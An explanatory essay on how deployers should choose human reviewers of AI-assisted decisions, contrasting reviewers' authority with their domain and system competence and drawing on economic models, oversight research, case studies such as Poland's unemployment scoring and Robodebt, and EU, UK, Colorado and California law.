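# Matching human reviewers of AI-assisted decisions to the stakes and the domain

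## What does it mean to match a reviewer to a decision?

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use AI systems to recommend, and sometimes make, decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, who gets an interview, or which brain scan a radiologist should open first. Many of these organisations also assign a person, the reviewer, to check the system's output before or after it takes effect. Lawyers and engineers call this human oversight, or keeping a "human in the loop", and the EU's AI Act includes a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems. The organisation that uses the system and picks the reviewer is the deployer. Matching a reviewer to a decision means choosing the reviewer and deciding what they may do, based on what the decision is about and how much harm a mistake would cause.

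Suppose a health insurer uses an AI system to read treatment requests and recommend whether to pay for them. A hospital requests a costly drug for a patient with lung cancer. The system recommends refusal because the patient has not yet tried a cheaper drug. The insurer's reviewer could be a clerk, a general physician or an oncologist (a cancer specialist).

The clerk can check that the file belongs to the right patient, that the policy was in force, and that the clause the system cites exists, but she cannot tell whether the cheaper drug would work. A general physician can read the whole medical record and may notice that the patient's kidneys would not tolerate that drug. He may well not know that a particular mutation in the tumour makes it close to useless, which an oncologist who treats this cancer would probably see at once. The oncologist can miss things too. The system might read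 only the typed fields of a request and skip the scanned letters. She would not learn this from her medical training, but the clerk might know it after checking a few thousand outputs.

The *scope* of a decision consists of its stakes, its domain and the number of people it affects. *Stakes* are how bad a wrong decision would be, including whether anyone can reverse it. An insurer that wrongly refuses a wheelchair can send one later, but if it wrongly refuses cancer treatment, it cannot undo the cancer's spread during the appeal. The domain of the cancer decision is oncology, and the decision affects one patient, though the same fault in the system may affect hundreds of others.

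*Formal authority* is the recognised right to approve, change or reject a decision. *Real authority* is effective control over what the organisation decides, which requires information and freedom from pressure as well as the formal right. A reviewer makes an *override* by replacing or rejecting the system's output, and a *deferral* by passing the case to someone expected to judge it better.

*Domain competence* is the ability to judge whether a decision is right in its own field. In this story, the oncologist has most of it. *System competence* is knowledge of what a given AI system does, where it fails and how to read its output, and the clerk may have most of that. A *credential* is a degree, licence or specialty certificate from a recognised body, and it is at best evidence of competence.

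### Authority for the stakes, competence for the domain

Matching a reviewer to a decision can mean matching authority to the stakes, so that the worse a mistake would be, the more power the reviewer has to stop or change the decision. It can also mean matching competence to the domain, so that someone who knows cancer reviews a cancer case and someone who knows lending reviews a loan application.

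Authority and expertise are easy to confuse because in a hospital the senior person usually knows more medicine. At an insurer, the head of claims may have the power to overturn any refusal but no medical training. If she reviews the case, her authority matches the stakes, but nobody has judged the medicine. If the insurer instead pays an oncologist for a written opinion, files it, and lets the refusal stand unless a claims manager objects, the reviewer knows the field but cannot change the decision. Stakes vary in degree, so a deployer can respond to higher stakes by sending a case up the hierarchy. This does not provide the expertise a domain requires unless someone higher up knows the field.

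In an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of the insurance and consulting group Marsh McLennan ask whether the "human" in the loop should understand the business process, understand the tool and where it might fail, or have the authority to override it. They say it depends on what the deployer wants from oversight. A deployer that wants accuracy needs someone who knows the subject matter, and one that wants legal compliance needs someone who knows the rules. They also think that some uses need no standing reviewer. Periodic checks are enough for a chatbot that tells customers where to find a form, while one that approves reimbursements may need a person in the loop. This is practitioners' opinion without data, but the advice to settle the purpose first is hard to dispute. An insurer needs the oncologist if it wants to catch medically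 wrong refusals, but the clerk is enough if it only wants to show that somebody looked.

### Why a person's presence is not enough

Early policy on government algorithms largely assumed that a person who checks a system's output can do so well. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, compared what 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or passed laws, ask of reviewers with the research on how people work with algorithms. Most of that research suggested that people cannot reliably do the job. Green argued that the policies therefore gave a false sense of security, letting agencies adopt faulty tools because a person was nominally in charge and shifting the blame for errors to low-level staff. He wanted agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to wait for public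 review and approval before using it. His conclusion covers the reviewers whom researchers had studied by 2021, and it leaves open the question that matching raises, which is whether better-chosen reviewers would do better.

Much of the trouble is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. It need not come from laziness. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points out that when a system is nearly always right, it is rational for a busy person to focus elsewhere. If nothing bad happens for a while, this habit becomes what the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called learned carelessness. Seeing the output first can also bias how a reviewer interprets the evidence. A judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant tends to notice the facts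 that agree with it. An oncologist who opens a file marked "refuse, cheaper drug not tried" may start by looking for proof that the patient tried the cheaper drug, and never ask whether the patient should.

Specialists can also be misled by AI suggestions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate. The paper also cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish tool that rates the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure is harder to interpret, because attentive officers with a good tool would also agree with it most of the time. The mammogram result is better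 evidence because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, a group of computer scientists, lawyers, psychologists and philosophers, start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They consider a reviewer effective if and only if he or she meets four conditions.

- *Causal power* is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard the output. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does a right to object in an office that ignores objections by default.
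- *Epistemic access* is sufficient knowledge of the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The reviewer may be unsure about plenty, so long as he or she knows enough to reduce the risk.
- *Self-control* means that the reviewer can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Lack of sleep can destroy it. So can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
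- *Fitting intentions* means that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for the other interests involved. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet every other condition and use the position to overwrite high rankings of applicants of colour.

Causal power corresponds roughly to authority, and epistemic access to competence, so matching deals with about half of the list. An oncologist with full power to overturn the refusal may still be tired after a long shift, or earn a bonus for keeping costs down. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar problem in hiring, where a manager must correct unfair outputs and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper.

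Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of the conditions and treat it as something that makes a reviewer more likely to meet them. They expect a physician with long experience of a disease to notice wrong diagnoses more readily than one with little, and they doubt that an incompetent reviewer can be effective at all. But epistemic access depends on circumstances as well as on the person. If the insurer shows the oncologist only the system's one-line reason and withholds the pathology report, she knows almost nothing about the case, however competent she is.

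Reviewers who lack power may also feel that they know less. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. How knowledgeable people feel can differ from what they know. Still, the result gives deployers some reason to doubt that they can take away a reviewer's authority without impairing the reviewer's judgement.

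Sterz and colleagues don't say how much power and knowledge is "sufficient". They leave the word vague on purpose, since the same oversight might be good enough in one context and useless in another. The matching principle gives a partial answer, in which the stakes would determine how much authority the reviewer needs and the domain would determine what he or she has to know.

### Different layers, different people

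*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight that involves more people than the single reviewer discussed so far. Its framework, which came out of a 2025 research seminar in Germany, separates a *task layer* from an *oversight layer*. The task layer consists of the decision, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer consists of the people who monitor that work and intervene in it, along with their tools and procedures. The layers describe roles, so one person can belong to both. For example, a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and overrides one of its findings is both doing the task and overseeing it.

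Gaube and colleagues then divide the oversight layer into at least three parts. *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs before they do harm. *Systemic oversight* follows many outputs over days or weeks and can lead to retraining or redesign. *Compliance oversight* enforces regulations and contracts. They work out the staffing for a hospital that uses AI to read head scans and for a company that uses it to score recorded job interviews.

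| Layer | Head scans | Job interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Reporting radiologists, who can interpret the scan and override the output | A hiring manager with training in assessing applicants, who can ignore the score |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers, who can investigate incidents and suspend the tool | A technician with training in technical benchmarks, who can stop the scoring |
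| Compliance | Regulators, compliance officers and accreditation bodies, who know the rules and can restrict the tool's use | Compliance officers with training in fairness problems, who can stop the scoring and propose fixes |

The layers need different people because each relies on different evidence. At the insurer, an oncologist reviewing one file can see that a refusal is wrong for that patient's tumour, but not that refusals of the same drug doubled after last month's software update. An analyst who watches the totals will spot the jump but won't know whether the old rate or the new one was medically right. Neither of them may know whether the insurer gave the patient the reasons the law requires, but a compliance officer should.

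Authority also differs between layers, but it does not simply rise with rank. In the framework's air traffic control case, front-line controllers may disable a malfunctioning system themselves, because aircraft in flight cannot wait for a committee to meet. Reviewers can also be competent in a domain without holding a credential. For devices that dose insulin automatically, the real-time reviewer is usually the patient, and sometimes a parent with no formal medical education. That person can override a dose or switch the automation off, and needs to be able to read glucose trends and check them against symptoms such as shakiness or sweating.

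The people who developed the framework worked through all of these cases on paper. Such exercises can expose weak spots in a plan. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed a risk that neither of two overseers would take responsibility. The exercises don't measure whether a deployer reduces harm by staffing the layers this way.

Gaube and colleagues allow the oversight layer to draw on domain experts or on people trained specifically to monitor AI systems. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes domain experts, who have the background to judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. The oncologist is a domain expert. The insurer could also employ an oversight expert with no medical degree who has studied where this particular system goes wrong and would know about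 the scanned letters.

Someone can know a field well and still not know how to oversee an AI system that works in it. Faas and colleagues gave four groups of three people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of student tests, which consisted of two exercises with 41 answers each. The participants had backgrounds in psychology or computer science. They often went through the tests one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They thought better of approaches that used knowledge of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to find points it had awarded without justification, or that made sure borderline cases got a fair grade. A workshop with twelve people is weak evidence, but EDPS reports something similar from cancer care. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended treatments, and its providers relied on oncologists to catch its errors, but many oncologists lacked the time, the tools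 or enough understanding of the system to challenge it with confidence.

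## How does lacking authority differ from lacking competence?

A reviewer lacks authority if they are not allowed to overrule an AI system, and lacks competence if they cannot tell when to overrule it. Both problems can produce the same record, a refusal signed by a human, but they have different causes and remedies. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as mediation by someone with both the competence and the authority to change an algorithm's output. A reviewer may have both, only competence, only authority, or neither.

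| | Can judge the case | Cannot judge the case |
|---|---|---|
| Can change the decision | An oncologist with the final say sees the mutation in the tumour and approves the costly drug. | A general physician with the final say doesn't know what the mutation means. He signs the refusal. The next day he overturns a different refusal that was correct. |
| Cannot change the decision | An oncologist writes that the refusal is wrong. A claims manager files her opinion and the refusal stands. | A clerk confirms that the policy was in force and passes the refusal on. |

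The table's rows show how much authority a reviewer has in practice. An oncologist whose contract gives her the final say still belongs in the lower row if her manager reverses her every time. The columns show competence, which changes from case to case. The oncologist loses most of her advantage if the next file is about a heart valve, and the clerk is the competent reviewer if the dispute is over whether the policy had lapsed.

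A panel of experts can be competent but lack authority. In 2020 the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. EDPS notes that Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, which had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

### Why an uninformed boss approves what she is given

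Economists worked out much of this for human organisations. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss and a subordinate who can carry out one of several projects. The boss has the formal right to choose. At first neither knows what any project is worth, but each can work to find out. If the subordinate learns their worth, he recommends the project that suits him best, which may not be the best one for her.

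If the boss, like her subordinate, has learned what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite and his recommendation makes no difference. If she has learned nothing, she approves whatever he proposes, because some of the alternatives are very bad and she might choose one of them by mistake. The subordinate then has real authority, although the right to decide is still hers.

How hard she looks depends on what she stands to gain. Let B be the value to her of her favourite project, E the chance that she becomes informed, and e the chance that he does. Let α be the fraction of B that she can expect if he gets his way. Her expected payoff is

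E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − the cost of her effort.

Each unit increase in E gains her (1 − αe)·B, so she keeps investigating until the burden of further effort would exceed that gain. She investigates more when the decision matters more to her, and less when the subordinate is usually informed and usually wants what she wants.

In AI-assisted decisions, the reviewer takes the boss's place and the AI system takes the subordinate's. The system always produces a recommendation, so e is 1. If it is right 95% of the time and a wrong recommendation is worth nothing to the reviewer, then α is 0.95, and she gains only 5% of what is at stake by investigating a case. She would gain 50% if the system were right half the time. These figures illustrate Sterz and colleagues' point that it is rational to attend less closely to a system that is nearly always right.

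A reviewer who lacks competence needs more effort to check a decision. An oncologist may recognise the mutation in a minute, so checking is worthwhile even for a 5% gain. A general physician might need a day with the research literature to do the same, and he has forty other files, so he signs without checking. He still has the right to refuse, but he controls the outcome about as little as the clerk does.

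B is also the decision's value to the reviewer, which for a salaried employee can be far lower than its value to the patient. High stakes for the patient don't make the reviewer check more carefully unless she also has a stake in the outcome.

An uninformed boss still has some power. Aghion and Tirole describe a variant in which she withholds approval until the subordinate proves that his project is not one of the harmful ones. This works only if he can give her evidence she can verify. Similarly, a general physician could refuse to sign until someone at the insurer attached the pathology report and a treatment guideline that supports the cheaper drug for this kind of tumour.

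The model also applies one level up, with the insurer's managers as the boss and the oncologist as the subordinate, where it suggests that lacking authority can reduce competence. The subordinate investigates less when an informed boss overrules him more often, and more when she gives him the right to decide, because his effort depends on the chance that his recommendation will count. An oncologist who expects managers to ignore her opinion has little reason to read the pathology report closely. This doesn't apply to the AI system, because people's trust doesn't affect how thoroughly software analyzes a case.

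The model understates the harm incompetent reviewers can do, because the people in it are either perfectly informed or know nothing, and those who know nothing are aware of it. They therefore never overrule a good recommendation out of misplaced confidence. Real reviewers do, and this is the main reason incompetence can be worse than a lack of authority.

### An illustration with numbers

The figures in this calculation are invented. Let p be the share of the AI system's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and overrides, f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides by mistake, and a the chance that an override stands. The net number of errors prevented per case is then

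a[p·d − (1 − p)·f].

Say the system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong and 950 right. An expert catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct outputs. A non-expert catches 20% and wrongly overrides 5%. If every override stands (a = 1), the results are as follows.

| Per 1,000 cases | Expert | Non-expert |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 30 | 10 |
| New errors created | 19 | 47.5 |
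| Net errors prevented | 11 | −37.5 |
| Overrides in total | 49 | 57.5 |

If no override stands (a = 0), both net figures are zero, so review without authority is useless. A reviewer who lacks competence can do harm, and the harm grows with the reviewer's authority. An insurer that let half of the non-expert's overrides stand would add about 19 errors per 1,000 cases, and one that let them all stand would add twice as many.

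The non-expert does so badly because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a low rate of mistaken overrides produces many of them. For review to help, d divided by f has to exceed (1 − p) divided by p, which here is 19. The expert's ratio is 30 and the non-expert's is 4. The non-expert would help only if the system were wrong in more than 20% of cases, while the expert would do harm if the system's error rate fell below about 3.2%. So a deployer that improves its system but keeps the same reviewers can turn a useful review into a harmful one.

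The calculation assumes that overriding a wrong output always corrects it, but the reviewer might replace one wrong treatment with another. It also assumes that people reverse good and bad overrides equally often, but a manager who reversed only the bad ones would be correcting the reviewer's mistakes.

The most important assumption is that both kinds of error are equally bad. If the system refuses a cancer drug that would have worked, the patient may die. If a reviewer approves a drug that won't work, the insurer loses money and the patient may suffer side effects. In a queue made up only of refusals, the non-expert would do as much good as harm if a wrong refusal were 4.75 times as bad as a wrong approval. People who think it's a hundred times as bad could reasonably prefer a soft-hearted clerk with full authority to no reviewer. But the benefit would come from the clerk's leniency, which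 they could get more cheaply by telling the system to refuse less often.

### Overrides that reviewers do not make

Staff at Polish job centres had a formal right to override a scoring system but seldom did. From 2014 to 2019, the system sorted unemployed people into three groups with access to different kinds of help. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the score was based on 24 pieces of information, 8 from registration and 16 from an interview at a computer. About 30% of people were placed in the group with the most serious difficulties, for whom local centres offered little. Unemployed people could not challenge their result.

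*Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"; Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) combines ministry records, interviews and a survey. Clerks accepted 99.4% of the results in the first six months. Just over half (51.7%) never changed one, and in 32% of offices nobody did. The system's error rate is unknown, but if it had put 5% of people in the wrong group, the clerks' changes to 0.6% of results could have corrected at most 12% of its errors.

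Like the 95% agreement rate among Spanish police officers, this figure doesn't show why people agreed, but the survey is more informative. In 2019 the researchers sampled 190 offices at random, picked one clerk in each, and asked what clerks did when a result seemed wrong to them. Only 18% said they always changed it, 40% usually did, 9% changed it about half the time, 24% usually left it alone, and 9% never changed it. By their own account, about two in five clerks let stand at least half of the results they thought were wrong. They may have been mistaken about some of those cases, but they had opinions and didn't act on them.

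AlgorithmWatch reports that most of the Polish clerks lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned an override. EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. It also lists heavy workloads, limited training and unclear guidelines. Lack of authority was therefore a prominent problem for the clerks, but one of several. *How context matters* (2025), a later study of the same system, likewise found that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped how staff oversaw it.

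The labour ministry drew the wrong lesson from the clerks' silence. Clerks changed only 0.58% of results while the ministry was calibrating the system, and in its documents the ministry took the absence of mass opposition among staff as a sign that the tool worked. Yet the same documents show that officials knew clerks were avoiding corrections. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, the ministry never properly tested whether the score measured what it was supposed to measure. The statistical model was also unsuitable because it treated "distance from the labour market" as a hidden trait that causes the things used to measure it, as if some inner quality of unemployed people determined their age and where they lived.

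Even the few recorded overrides don't show everything clerks did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that clerks who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to correct it openly, and that some worked around it instead. The interview allowed this because clerks chose which item on a fixed list best matched what a person had said. A clerk who adjusts the answers to get a sensible score exercises real authority but is recorded as agreeing with the algorithm.

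A lawsuit against the US insurer UnitedHealth is much closer to the cancer example, but so far it rests on allegations. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program, nH Predict, to deny care in violation of patients' insurance agreements. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans within the US public insurance scheme for older people. The program projects how long a patient will need care, such as a stay in rehabilitation. InsuranceNewsNet, in *Minnesota judge*, recounts an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which claimed that internal documents showed managers setting clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program had projected.

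If the insurer applied such a goal to each patient, a projection of 20 days would leave a clinician less than five hours of leeway. If it applied the goal to an average, she could give one patient an extra week only by taking the days from others. Either way, she might know how long her patient needed and have the formal right to say so, but have almost no real authority.

UnitedHealth disputes the account. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, in the trade publication Becker's, reports that a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that includes naviHealth, said the company does not use the tool to make coverage determinations. If that's true, the tool informs clinicians and they decide. Both accounts could still be true, because a company can leave every determination to clinicians and still judge them by how closely they follow the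 tool's projections.

Much of the litigation has been over the documents that could settle this. The families of two dead patients brought the case in 2023, and in February 2025 a judge let part of it go ahead. In March 2026 a magistrate judge granted, in whole or in part, six of the plaintiffs' seven categories of document requests (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). These include internal records on whether the company designed the technology to override doctors' clinical judgement, according to the legal news service Law360 (*Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). In August 2026 the two sides were still in a pretrial dispute over an amendment to the insurer's defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). The 1% goal therefore remains a press claim about documents, and no trial has tested it.

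### Overrides that make things worse

Judges who decide on bail have the authority that the Polish clerks lacked. When an algorithm recommends releasing or detaining a defendant before trial, the judge can do the opposite without asking a supervisor. The economists Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared such overrides with the algorithm's recommendations and found that most of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. More authority could not have helped those judges, because they were already free to override the algorithm, and that freedom let their mistakes take effect.

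Incompetence can also lead reviewers to agree with a system when they shouldn't. EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in short written cases, some of which came with a recommendation from a machine-learning system. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' accuracy fell significantly. No manager was pressing them to agree. They had medical training but seem to have lacked enough system competence to see that a readable explanation can accompany a bad answer. EDPS reports a similar gap in the Basque Country, where courts use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. Judges and police officers reportedly often had too little training to interpret its scores.

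An incompetent reviewer may sign off on everything or overturn cases almost at random, depending on her temperament and on how confident the system's output looks. A reviewer who rarely overrides the system may therefore have the authority to do so but lack the competence, and a high override rate doesn't prove good judgement.

### Too little time or information

Some reviewers have both authority and competence and still fail because they have only thirty seconds or half the file. A doctor who signs refusals in seconds may be an excellent oncologist. Her record makes her look powerless because she rarely overrides a decision, and her mistakes look like those of someone who never studied cancer.

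Aghion and Tirole treat shortages of attention and time as ways a boss loses real authority. A boss with many subordinates has less attention for each, so she learns less about each project and approves more bad ones. Urgency has the same effect. If delay reduces a project's value, she investigates only briefly before approving it, or approves it without investigating if she trusts the subordinate enough. An insurer that gives its oncologist a hundred refusals a day to review reduces her real authority, even though her job description stays the same.

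The Australian welfare agency Centrelink, for example, used a system known as Robodebt between 2016 and 2019 to match tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported. Mismatches often led to debt notices, which staff were formally responsible for checking. EDPS says that staff had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the system, but that internal policies and performance targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy. Many employees processed notices without a proper review. They needed a smaller quota, or a target that counted wrong notices against them. Training or a written reminder that they could say no would have done little to help.

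Missing information is usually easier to fix than missing competence, so it is worth checking for first. The insurer can quickly give the oncologist a missing pathology report, but a clerk who received the same report would still lack an oncologist's training.

### Reading the override records

Deployers often count overrides because the number is easy to get, but the count alone is not very informative. In the illustration above, the two reviewers override at similar rates, 49 cases in 1,000 for the expert and 57.5 for the non-expert, but about 61% of the expert's overrides are right, compared with 17% of the non-expert's.

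Low override rates are just as ambiguous. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often a boss overrules subordinates as one measure of real authority, but warn that the count must be corrected for self-censorship, because people stop making proposals they expect to be rejected. Reviewers do this too. An oncologist whose first ten overrides were all reversed may not attempt an eleventh, and a year later her record will look like perfect agreement with the system. A reviewer may also sensibly let small errors go and save her objections for cases that matter, which Aghion and Tirole distinguish from rubber-stamping.

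A useful record therefore has to include what the reviewer thought, what she decided, whether her decision stood, and whether it was right. The deployer can learn what she thought by asking for her view before she sees the system's output, which EDPS suggests for work that isn't urgent. Finding out whether she was right requires an independent judgement of a random sample of cases, including those where she agreed with the system. Later outcomes are a poor substitute because they don't show what would have happened under a different decision. An insurer that pays for the costly drug never finds out how that patient would have done on the cheaper one, and a court never sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved on release.

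Deployers can also plant cases with known errors. Airport security software, for example, inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage and immediately shows the screener whether she spotted them. An insurer could add invented refusals to the review queue, as long as nobody mistakes them for real patients' cases. This evidence helps distinguish the three failures.

| What to check | Missing authority | Missing competence | Missing time or information |
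|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's own view before she sees the output | Often right, but the final decision follows the system | Often wrong, even with the full file and enough time | Gets better with more time or a fuller file |
| Her overrides | Rare, or managers reverse them | Stand, but do no better than the system | Become rarer as the queue grows |
| Planted errors | She catches them in a private test but lets them pass in live work | She misses them in both | She catches them on quiet days |

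If two insurance offices handle similar patients with the same system and one never overrides it, the manager or the workload is probably the reason. When 32% of Polish offices made no corrections, that should have raised the question of whether management or workload was the reason there.

None of these signs is conclusive, and a reviewer can have all three problems. She may also have the wrong aims. EDPS cites experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, who were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. The records would look the same whether an oncologist let a refusal stand to save the insurer money or because she was afraid to object. The deployer may learn more by talking to her privately than by adding another column to the spreadsheet, though she has reasons not to be frank in either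 case.

The diagnosis matters because a remedy for one failure does nothing for the other. Training raises d and lowers f, but if a is zero, the result is still zero. Training an oncologist who lacks authority improves her written opinions but not the decisions. The Polish ministry tried to encourage corrections, partly by adding a list of standard reasons that clerks could select when they changed a result. Such a list saves typing, but it doesn't protect a clerk whose manager has told her not to override.

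A new job title can raise a without changing d or f. Suppose the insurer names its general physician "senior oncology reviewer" and lets him overturn any refusal. He still doesn't know how the mutation affects the cheaper drug. If he performs like the non-expert in the illustration, his reviews go from making no difference to adding 37.5 errors per 1,000 cases.

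## What do current laws ask of the person who reviews?

Most general laws on automated decisions require that a reviewer be able to change the result, but they are vaguer about what the reviewer must know. The knowledge they do mention is mostly about the AI system. Among the main general laws in the EU, the UK, Colorado and California, only a Colorado draft of August 2026 expressly required the reviewer to understand the subject of the decision.

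The laws also use reviewers for different purposes. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign suitable people to oversee them. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which became law in May 2026, lets people request a human review after an AI-assisted decision goes against them. Under EU and UK data-protection law and California's privacy rules, a decision is exempt from some or all of the rules on automated decisions if a human took a real part in it.

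| Law or guidance | Authority to overrule | Training on the system | Knowledge of the subject | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | "Competence", undefined | Two separate checks for certain biometric identifications |
| EU data-protection guidance | Yes | Not specified | "Competence", undefined | No token involvement |
| UK regulator's guidance | Yes | Yes | "Competence", undefined | No token involvement |
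| Colorado statute | Yes | Training to conduct the review, and information about the output | Not specified, but the reviewer must consider primary evidence | No defaulting to the output |
| Colorado draft rules, August 2026 | Yes, with protection from pressure | Yes | In proportion to the nature and consequences of the outcome | A different person from the original decision-maker, where feasible |
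| California privacy rules | Yes | The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output | Not specified, but the reviewer must analyse relevant information | Not specified |

### When a human takes a decision outside the rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based *solely* on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation could try to avoid this restriction by having someone approve decisions without reviewing them. Europe's data-protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they revised in 2018, which require more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

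In the guidelines, "competence" presumably means ability, since they list authority separately, though in European legal writing it can also mean legal power, as in "the competent authority". The guidelines don't specify whether this is the ability to read the system's output or to judge the case itself.

Having a person review the result at the end may not take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. It held that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so Article 22 may apply to the score even if a loan officer formally makes the final choice.

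The UK rewrote its version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act sets no qualifications for the human involved. When organisations judge whether involvement is meaningful, they must consider how far they reach the decision by profiling the person it affects. Ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful.

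The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, says in its guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the AI's recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. It also advises organisations to train reviewers and give them suitable incentives and support.

The 2025 act generally allows solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, such as a chance to contest the result and obtain human intervention. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. An insurer that refuses to pay for cancer drugs in Britain would so have a strong reason to claim that its reviewer's involvement was meaningful. That claim would be hard to defend if the reviewer were a clerk who only checks policy dates, because she cannot judge whether to go against a medical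 recommendation.

California's privacy regulations, whose rules on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027, contain a more precise test. As Taft's *Reminder* (2026) sets it out, human involvement requires a reviewer who

- knows how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision,
- reviews and analyses that output and any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of this analysis.

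The knowledge this test requires is system competence. Suppose a California lender trains a loan officer to read a credit score, gives her the applicant's file and lets her decide. If she actually analyses both the score and the file, the lender's system falls outside the definition of automated decision-making technology, and the lender does not have to give the applicant the notices or choices that the regulations require for such technology.

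California's wording fits slightly better with the view that reviewers don't need expertise in the subject they review. The regulators specified the knowledge they wanted, and a business could fairly argue that they would have included subject expertise if they had meant to require it. One could also argue that the test requires this expertise indirectly, since nobody can analyse a company's accounts or a medical record without understanding the contents.

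If a system meets the definition, the business must generally let people opt out of it for significant decisions, or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes exceptions in *A view from DC*, including one for some hiring or admissions tools that only assess a person's ability to perform. Small companies may also fall outside the regulations. A separate California measure, Senate Bill 947, deals with discipline and dismissal at work.

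An exemption for human involvement gives companies a reason to appoint a reviewer who actually decides, or only to appear to have done so. The people affected may have trouble telling which a company has done, because a company that believes it qualifies for the exemption has no reason to send them the notice about the system.

Colorado's statute, by contrast, applies whenever an AI output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. As Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains, a company therefore remains subject to the law even if a human reviews every output before the final decision. This gives the company less reason to exaggerate what the reviewer does.

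### The EU's duty to assign competent people

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a high-risk system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. This resembles the matching principle, but it applies to the measures as a whole, so a provider could respond to greater risk with better warnings or a stop button, without anyone looking for a more knowledgeable reviewer. Canada's federal rules, by contrast, tie human involvement to defined impact levels.

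Article 14(4) requires the system to enable reviewers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits, monitor its operation, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. Reviewers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to interrupt the system. Apart from these last powers, the list covers competence in using the system. The provider of the insurer's system would have to help an oncologist learn that it skips scanned letters, but nothing on the list requires the insurer to choose an oncologist as the reviewer.

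That obligation, if there is one, comes from Article 26(2), which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. Since training is listed separately, competence should mean more than having attended a course on the software. If the system recommends cancer treatments, competence presumably includes some knowledge of cancer. But the recital that explains the deployer's duties specifically mentions AI literacy, and Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A deployer could cite both to defend assigning a clerk who is well trained on the system but has no medical expertise.

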